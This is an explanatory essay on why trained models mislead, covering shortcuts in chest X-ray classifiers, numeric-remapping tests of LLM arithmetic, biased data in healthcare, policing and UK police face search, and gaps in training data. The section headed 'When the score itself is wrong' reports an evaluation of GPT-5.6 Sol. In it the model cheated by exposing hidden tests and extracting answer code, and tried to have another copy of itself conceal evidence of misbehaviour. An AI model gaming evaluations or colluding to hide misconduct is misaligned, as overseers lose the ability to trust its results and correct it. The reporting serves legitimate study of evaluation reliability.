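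They also propose a way to reveal the ambiguity by training several models at once and penalising any two that respond to the same features. For each model, they calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty is highest when two models' lists of sensitivities, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. For the parcel model the list is (a, b), and the contents rule and the colour rule are one pair with no penalty and no loss. In a photograph, models could avoid the penalty by responding to meaningless variations in single pixels, so another term restricts them to variations that occur in natural images. On a task of answering questions about pictures, the method produced three models that gave the same answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the image.

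### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A rule such as "red boxes are fragile" is a shortcut because it works on the training distribution for a reason unrelated to the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues use the term for rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging.

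In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

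A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The gap arose because 34.2 percent of patients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. A separate model that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two institutions. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, though most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

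The shortcut doesn't help within either hospital, because all the patients there are at the same hospital. The jointly trained model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, compared with 0.802 for a model trained only on Mount Sinai data. On NIH patients it scored 0.733, compared with 0.750 for the NIH model. The score of 0.931 therefore reflected almost no improvement in reading lungs.

To test whether the difference in rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 percent in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

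| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the inside and outside results were nearly the same. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model's inside results were, but its Indiana results did not improve. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana figure could be off by about 0.09. The gap between the inside and outside results is well established in all four unequal sets, but the apparent decline in the Indiana column is less certain.

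The pneumonia model learned a shortcut because, on the pooled data, using the hospital gave a better score than ignoring it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, in which different rules score equally well. With underspecification, a training run may find the right rule by luck, and training more copies improves the odds. But when the shortcut scores better, every successful run will tend to find it, and choosing the copy with the highest held-out score makes the problem worse.

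Covid-19 detectors provide a more extreme example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of training set that several published detectors had used. It combined 408 images of Covid-19 patients from scientific articles and websites with more than 112,000 images of other patients from the NIH, so every difference between the two sources coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The same gap appeared with simpler models and in a test that counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The latter result makes it less likely that the Spanish cases were merely harder to see.

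DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the model was using. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left-right markers, so they swapped the markers between an image with Covid-19 and one without. The model's estimated odds of Covid-19 for the image without it rose by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. This result is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes.

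Their study also weakens the usual defence, testing at another hospital, because some shortcuts work there too. The models could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both old and new hospitals. If either is linked to the disease in both places, a model that uses it will score better on the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of Covid-19. They measured the half that disappeared, but inferred that shortcuts also account for some of the rest, without measuring how much. Zech and colleagues mention a plainer case, in which a model learns to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Such a model would pass tests at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

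### Arithmetic with the numbers changed

A language model's high score on a familiar benchmark may also reflect familiarity with its problems. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* by changing the numbers in word problems while keeping the reasoning the same. In one original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A language model writes each problem as a formula and proposes new numbers, ordinary code computes the new answer, and automatic checks discard versions whose wording no longer fits.

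The test covered three open models, run without external tools. After the checks, 732 altered problems remained from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) solved 87.8 percent of them, DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) 80.6 percent and Gemma4 (31 billion) 74.2 percent. On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, all three models solved between 96 and 100 percent.

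Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, but these figures overstate the effect for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1. All the altered problems come from the 1,885 originals that GPT-OSS had solved, and the drops are measured from 100 percent. Gemma4 had solved only 1,627 originals, so it can have solved at most 86 percent of that set. If the 732 problems were typical of the set, Gemma4's own drop was at most about 12 points and DeepSeek-R1's at most about 7. GPT-OSS did start from 100 percent, but some of its 12-point drop may reflect lucky answers on the originals, since the study kept only problems it had solved once. GPT-OSS also spent an average of 8 seconds on each altered problem, compared with 26 on each original, so the two runs may have differed in more than the numbers in the problems.

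There is still moderate evidence that the original GSM8K score overstates these models' ability. Unlike the exchange of X-ray markers, this evidence does not identify a shortcut. Memorised answers would explain the failures, but so would calculation errors, truncated answers, or faulty problems that the automatic checks missed. The near-perfect results on the simpler collections suggest that the models do not merely recall answers.

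### What it takes to break a tie

Defenders of machine learning can reply that a tie is easy to break once somebody finds a case on which the tied models disagree. In the parcel example, adding one brown box of glass to the training data leaves a = 1 and b = 0 as the only setting with zero loss. More varied data, stress tests and built-in constraints all work this way, but each requires knowledge that the held-out score does not provide.

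To add the right data, the firm must either know that the colour of the box matters or collect so widely that a brown box turns up anyway. Wide collection is a reasonable policy because it breaks many accidental links at once, including some that nobody has thought of, but it can also create new ones. The pneumonia model could not have gained from recognising the hospital if it had been trained on either hospital's data alone. That shortcut appeared when Zech and colleagues pooled the two. Making the pneumonia rates equal closed the gap, but to choose that remedy, someone had to suspect already that the model was using the hospital.

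Someone has to decide in advance what a stress test will check. D'Amour and colleagues found that their image models' results on different stress tests were only weakly related, so a copy that did well on pixelated images might still do badly on low-contrast ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one named shortcut in a set of X-rays. The detectors found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one widely used Covid-19 collection and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the detectors weren't designed to find.

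Developers can use a constraint to build in what the model should ignore. Teney and colleagues point out that the right constraint depends on the task. A model that has to recognise birds should prefer shape to colour and texture, while the opposite preference can make sense for traffic signs or medical images. A constraint can also miss some of the unwanted cues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models still learned to recognise the source of X-rays after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed the differences in age and image processing that had spoiled earlier Covid-19 collections. The researchers could only guess at the remaining cue, perhaps the patient's posture or the signature of a machine reserved for the Covid-19 ward.

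The knowledge doesn't have to come before training, however. DeGrave and colleagues discovered the role of the markers by examining finished models. Teney and colleagues' method produces rival rules that nobody has to name first, and a person can then look at the inputs on which they disagree. Someone still has to recognise the right rule, which is easy for birds and street scenes but much harder for a faint shadow on a lung. There also have to be inputs on which the rules disagree. The firm won't see its two models disagree until it comes across a brown box of glass or thinks to test one. Where both conditions hold, developers can repair underspecification, and the sceptic's complaint applies only to those who stop at the held-out score.

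### When the score itself is wrong

More varied data will not help if the score rewards the wrong thing. If a hospital wants to know how ill its patients are but trains a model to predict the cost of their care, adding more patients to the data will not fix the problem. Tests of finished models can have the same fault, as an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026.

METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon on a set of software tasks, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A task is meant to count as complete when the model has done the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol also got credit in other ways. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the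 tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating, and it detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
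|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Every row uses the same model and the same attempts, but changing the definition of success moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate is unstable partly because only five of the 228 tasks in the test set are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. Reclassifying a few attempts at long tasks can shift the result a lot. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

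METR's figures come from a test, so we can't tell from them how the model came to cheat. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often it cheats. But reinforcement learning is one obvious way the model could have learned to. Suppose that during GRPO training every honest attempt at a programming problem fails, and one attempt passes by reading the hidden tests. If the reward program checks only whether the tests pass, the cheating attempt earns the same reward as an honest solution would, and training makes it more probable. A better search would find such exploits more often.

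Penalising detected cheating brings back the tie, because a model that doesn't cheat and one that cheats unnoticed get the same score. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was open enough to detect, and it credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR writes that it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to evade detection, and a test before release cannot settle whether they have.

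## Biased training data

Premise 2 of the argument against trust is that the problem lies in the data as well as the score. A model can fit its records almost perfectly and still mislead its users because the records misrepresent the cases those users care about.

### Where the distortion enters

Suppose the delivery firm wants to predict which parcels will arrive late, and its drivers record some trips but not others. Let x stand for the facts about a trip, such as its length and district, and y for the outcome, late or on time. Let R = 1 mean that the driver recorded the trip. The firm wants to know P(x, y), the probability of each combination among all its trips. Its model learns from the training distribution, which covers only the recorded ones:

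P(x, y | R = 1) = P(x, y) × P(R = 1 | x, y) / P(R = 1)

The bar means "given that". The formula multiplies the true probability of each kind of trip by the chance that a driver records it, then divides by the average chance of recording. So a kind of trip that drivers record twice as often as average makes up twice its true share of the training data. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases in the data and the cases the system will be used on.

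Selection bias can occur even when every record is accurate, but measurement bias is a systematic error in the recorded facts that a model uses as inputs. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), the device misses low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, so any model that uses its readings inherits the error.

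Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded answer (y) and the answer the user wants. The same article notes that the dermatologists who label pictures of skin for training are less accurate on darker skin. A model that learns to reproduce their labels will also reproduce their mistakes.

The records can also depend on the system's own earlier decisions, which is called feedback. If the firm stops serving an address because its model predicts delays there, it never finds out whether the prediction was right.

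Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't fix any of these problems. If drivers recorded a random tenth of their trips, the firm's estimate of how often parcels are late would get closer to the true rate as records accumulated. When the recording is biased, the estimate settles on a wrong value and the firm grows more confident in it. Testing on held-out trips doesn't help either, because those trips come from the same biased records.

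Machine learning researchers also use "bias" to mean a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. The firm's first model, minutes = w × kilometres, assumes that time is proportional to distance. This kind of bias is useful because no model could generalise without it. Biased data also differ from data with a gap. If drivers never recorded a country trip, the firm would have no evidence about the countryside, whereas biased records give it evidence for a false conclusion.

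### Reweighting and its limits

A standard correction for selection bias is to weight each record by one divided by its chance of being recorded. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 trips in town and 1,000 in the country, and drivers record nine in ten of the town trips but one in ten of the country trips, whether or not the parcel is late.

| | All trips | Late | Recorded trips | Recorded late | Weight | Weighted late |
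|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Country | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 130 | | 500 |

In the raw records, 13 percent of parcels are late. The weights restore the true figure of 25 percent but make the estimate less stable, because one mistyped country trip now counts as ten. A common formula for this loss divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 360. For estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted records are worth roughly as much as 360 trips picked at random.

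The correction works here because the chance of recording depends only on the district, and the firm knows the district of every trip. Now suppose country drivers tend to leave out late trips because they are embarrassed by them, and record 20 of the 400 late trips and 80 of the 600 punctual ones. They still record one country trip in ten, so the firm applies the same weight of 10 and estimates that 200 country parcels were late. Its overall estimate is 15 percent, which is better than the 11 percent in the raw records but still far below the true 25 percent.

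The firm couldn't discover this error from its records. If 200 of 1,000 country parcels had been late and drivers had recorded a random tenth of the trips, the firm would expect the same 100 records, 20 of them for late parcels. To tell the two situations apart, it would need information from another source, perhaps phone calls to customers whose deliveries the drivers didn't record.

Reweighting the training data cannot supply cases that had no chance of being recorded. It also does not correct measurement bias or label bias, because it changes how much each record counts, not what it contains.

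### Why asthma looked protective

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. A neural network was the most accurate. Course slides by Verma and Gill (2021) give its AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient one weight. But a third method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

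In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than patients in general. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that this was because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek medical help sooner.

Suppose 20 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die with ordinary care and 5 percent with intensive care, while 10 percent of other pneumonia patients die with ordinary care. If every asthmatic gets intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5 percent for asthmatics and 10 percent for everyone else. A model that learns these rates will predict accurately as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics the same way. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home first, and their risk of death will rise from 5 to 20 percent.

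This is a form of label bias. The hospital recorded whether patients died after the care they received, but doctors deciding whether to admit patients need to know whether they would die without it. Reweighting can't help in this example, because no asthmatic got ordinary care. Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold intensive care from people who need it.

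The same records are fine for other purposes. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients usually get. Whether data are biased depends on the question as well as the records, so nobody can certify a dataset as unbiased for every use.

The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. They could easily change the weight it gave to asthma, whereas the neural network had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about. Later work supports their caution. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a newer kind of model that fits a separate curve to each fact about the patient and adds up the results, so a doctor can inspect and edit every curve. In this model, chest pain and heart disease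 also appeared to lower the risk, a pattern that the readable rules of the 1990s had missed. The suggested explanation, that these patients also get faster and more aggressive treatment, is plausible but remains an assumption.

The newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, so hospitals may not have to give up accuracy for a model they can read. But people reading a model will catch only the patterns they know to be wrong. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma, and a distortion that matched their expectations would have been much harder to notice.

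### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so an algorithm ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

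Cost also depends on whether people get to see a doctor. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so have higher medical costs. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,500 in a Black patient who gets fewer appointments. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500, a white patient qualifies with four conditions and a Black patient needs five, even if the model predicts every patient's costs perfectly.

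The real algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), so comparing its accuracy between the two groups would have revealed no problem. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' illnesses instead, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. *A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* reports that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

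A share of 46.5 percent would make the selection fair by this standard. How close a hospital would get to that share by retraining the algorithm depends on the new label it chooses. The 2025 study tests a tool for choosing the label. The study compares three possible labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) in a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and reports that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased of the three. Such a tool can compare only labels that somebody has already recorded. A count of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

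When the label is wrong, even extra information about each patient can do harm. Suppose the model is also given each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. People who live far away make fewer visits, so using distance improves the model's cost predictions but gives remote patients lower scores than equally ill patients who live nearby.

The evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that Obermeyer and colleagues said their findings may not apply elsewhere. The size of the effect will certainly differ between hospitals, but the same bias can arise wherever the label depends on access to care as well as on illness, as most treatment records do.

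### Records that a system creates for itself

A system's decisions can also produce the data for its next round of training. Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, and each patrol sent to either one records one crime. Because of past patrols, the police start with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B. They have 100 patrols a month to allocate.

If the police divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, each month A gets 60 patrols and 60 new records, and B gets 40 of each. After a year the totals are 780 and 520, still a ratio of 60 to 40, and the police have thirteen times as much data supporting the false belief that A has 50% more crime than B. If they instead send every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, the gap widens.

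| Months | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| 12 | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |

A test on new data would support the false belief, because each month the police predict that A will have more crime and then record crimes only in A.

When patrols go to both districts, the police can correct for the bias by counting crimes per patrol, since they know how many patrols they sent. This gives 60 crimes from 60 patrols in A and 40 from 40 in B, so the rates are equal. This is reweighting with a known chance of recording. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proposes a correction on the same principle, which gives a discovered crime less influence the more likely the police were to patrol that district. In the paper's model, crimes that the public reports weaken the feedback but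 do not remove it. Reweighting fails once every patrol goes to A, because zero crimes from zero patrols gives no rate for B.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although survey-based estimates put drug use at about the same level in both groups. The study was a simulation, so it does not describe what Oakland officers did, but it shows that an algorithm with no information about race can reproduce an uneven pattern of past policing.

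### The face search in the UK's police database

Bias is harder to trace when outsiders can test a model but cannot see its training data. UK police forces use such a model to identify people in pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images, or photographs of people police have detained. A program from the company Cognitec scores each stored image for its similarity to the face in the picture and lists the best matches. Police can limit the list to images that score above a set threshold.

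The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes a test of this program in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and film extras and others from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another picture of the volunteer, and the hit rate is the share of these searches that found it. In 3,914 searches, it held none, so any match was wrong, and the false-positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one match.

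With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A program with no threshold also returns a list of strangers when the right person isn't there, so the choice of threshold matters a lot. The table gives rates in percent.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
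| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At 0.80, the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The difference between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if a single volunteer had caused all the false matches among white subjects. The same caution applies to the press report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women (9.9 percent) as for white women (0.1 percent).

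Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the program still worked better for some racial groups than others. Its hit rate at that setting was 97.9 percent for Asian subjects, 91.3 percent for white subjects and 86.9 percent for Black subjects.

A false match harms the stranger whose custody image appears on the list, and that stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the results also depend on whom the police look for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 percent of the wrong top matches and white men 4 percent. When the laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9 percent and white men's rose to 29 percent. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black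 women account for about 1 percent of the arrests it used, so their share of the wrong matches was still about nine times their share of the searches.

### Who chose the threshold

The Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the program finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reached that rate, and the groups' results differ most at those thresholds. The authorities have refused to say which threshold police use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025).

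Police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year when the test results came out. According to Wilding and Boffey, they learned of it in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) dates both the order and its reversal to November 2024. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

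The forces had some reason to complain, because the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent with the higher threshold. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only 7 points, but its volunteers posed for good photographs, and a blurred CCTV image can give a true match a low score. The missing matches could have been correct identifications from poor images or strangers who should never have been on the list, and it is impossible to tell from the two percentages alone how many there were of each.

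### What the test cannot show about training data

The laboratory's 2025 test of Cognitec's program measured error rates but did not examine the training data, so it does not show that training on too few Black and Asian faces caused the difference in error rates. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, nevertheless gives the test as an example of what happens when training data lack diversity.

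Other causes could produce the same rates. Cameras may record less detail in darker skin, for example, or the program may lose detail when it processes the image. The false-positive rate at 0.80 was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. A general shortage of Black faces would not easily explain that difference, though a shortage of Black women's faces might. To find the cause, someone would have to retrain the same program on a different mix of faces, change nothing else, and repeat the test.

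The history of face recognition provides some indirect evidence that training data matter. According to an article in Policing Insight, early systems learned from small collections of mostly white male faces. A 2018 study found error rates 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for white men. Developers have since trained their systems on much larger and deliberately balanced collections, and in US government tests the leading algorithms now have false-positive rates below 0.5 percent, though the rates are still slightly higher for non-white faces. But developers also began to test for bias and adjust their systems to reduce it in the same period, so the improvement has several possible causes.

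The police can choose a better program without knowing the cause. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the planned replacement's results on the same photographs. The replacement scores matches on a different scale. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two gives a hit rate of 100 percent and no false positives for any group.

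This is a large improvement, but the laboratory located the gap between true and false matches after seeing the scores, and only 401 people took part. Sixty of them were Black women, and finding no false matches among 60 people cannot rule out a true rate of nearly 5 percent. At settings outside the gap, some differences between groups return. At a stricter setting with an overall hit rate of 95 percent, the hit rate was 90.2 percent for Black women and 95.3 percent for Black men. At a looser setting with an overall false positive rate of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though differences of this size could be due to chance in so small a test. Poor images could close the gap by lowering the scores of true matches. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, which gives each search many more chances to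 find a lookalike. In its *Summary* (2025) of these results, the Home Office says it will use other evidence as well when it chooses the settings, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use.

### What the police inspectorate found

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches. HMICFRS announced its findings and 16 recommendations in November 2026 in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. It considers the technology valuable when police use it appropriately, but found oversight and safeguards inconsistent. Some less experienced investigators did not know that officers are supposed to confirm every match by other means. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* (2026), inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and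 April of that year. They found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

Inspectors also found custody images that forces should have deleted but that could still be searched. This is selection bias in the database, separate from any bias in the program. Only people whose photographs are in the database can be falsely matched, so each image kept by mistake exposes someone to a risk that the rules were meant to prevent.

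It is still unknown whether the algorithm's bias has led to wrongful arrests. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025, but POST mentions the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026 in which the technology was implicated. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and this is hard to determine partly because the forces' records are incomplete. Forces must audit 1 percent of their searches, but LBC reports that 22 of them submitted incomplete audit returns or none, and Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance, says that forces often fail to record how they use the technology. If police question and release an innocent person, the data available to a later study may not record it.

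## Incomplete training data

Training data can also lack examples of some kinds of cases, but a trained model will still produce an answer when it meets one. Whether anyone should rely on that answer depends on where it comes from and how often such cases occur.

### Two rules that fit the same three rows

Suppose an engineer has a sealed box with two switches and one output. She writes 1 for on and 0 for off, and she has records of three of the four combinations.

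| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Recorded output | "Or" | "Exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no record | 1 | 0 |

The rule "or" gives 1 when at least one switch is on, and "exclusive or" gives 1 when exactly one is on. In a house, a doorbell with a button at each of two doors follows "or", and a staircase light with a switch on each floor follows "exclusive or". Both rules fit the three records perfectly but disagree about the missing row. A million more records of the same three combinations would not help the engineer choose between the rules.

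A learning program will fill in the fourth row anyway, and its answer depends on its design. Suppose the program gives each switch a weight, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and outputs 1 if the total is above ½. To fit the second and third rows, each weight must be above ½. Their sum is then more than 1, so the program outputs 1 for the fourth row, which is correct for a doorbell but not for a staircase light.

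### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that no learning program has a general advantage over another on inputs outside the training data. According to the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems*, this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, applies when the recorded answers contain no noise and the loss is the share of wrong answers on those inputs.

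A larger box shows why the theorem holds. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations. If the records cover 1,000 of them, the outputs for the other 24 could be any pattern of 0s and 1s, so 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) fit the records. For each missing combination, half of these rules give 0 and half give 1, so any answer a program gives matches half of the rules. Averaged over all the rules, every program gets 12 of the 24 missing combinations right.

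Choosing a learning method carefully does not improve this average. Developers often choose by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and picks the method that does best on it. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst, and found that neither has an overall advantage. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he concedes that it is difficult to construct a case in which picking the worst method wins. But if each case is weighted by the size of the win, there must be as many cases in which picking the worst method wins as cases in which it loses.

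The theorem does not show that learning fails in practice, because its average gives every possible rule equal weight. Under most of the 16.8 million rules, the 24 missing answers are unrelated to the 1,000 recorded ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the mathematics, says that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that most of them do not occur in the real world, which is "massively structured" in ways a learner can exploit.

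The theorem is consistent with this reply. In the 2020 paper's formula, a program's performance depends on how well its preferences match the rules that actually occur. Suppose nine in ten boxes that fit the three records are doorbells, and a program answers "or" 80 percent of the time. Its expected accuracy on the missing row is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A program that always answers "or" reaches 0.9. If doorbells and staircase lights are equally common, every program gets 0.5, as the theorem predicts.

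The three records can't show that nine boxes in ten are doorbells, so anyone who relies on the model's answer for the missing row needs other evidence for a claim like this. Pointing out that the world has structure isn't enough, because a staircase light is as orderly as a doorbell.

### How much is missing

A gap matters little if the missing case hardly ever occurs and does no harm when it does. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 100,000 cases, and a developer collects 100,000 cases at random. The chance that none of them contains the event is

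(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

The developer will get one example on average but has a 37 percent chance of getting none. With 200,000 cases, the chance is still 14 percent.

One kind of rare event may be negligible, but there are often many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000, each occurring in 1 of every 100,000 cases, so that together they make up 1 percent of all cases. A sample of 100,000 cases will miss about 368 of the kinds, contain about 368 exactly once, and contain the other 264 or so more than once. The missing kinds account for about 0.37 percent of future cases, or one in 272.

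A real developer doesn't know how many kinds exist, but can still estimate the size of the gap. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom he credited with the idea:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

In the example, this gives 368 / 100,000, or 0.37 percent, which agrees with the true figure. The method works because a case removed at random from the sample will be unlike any of the remaining cases only if it was the sole example of its kind. The share of such cases therefore indicates how often a new case will be unfamiliar.

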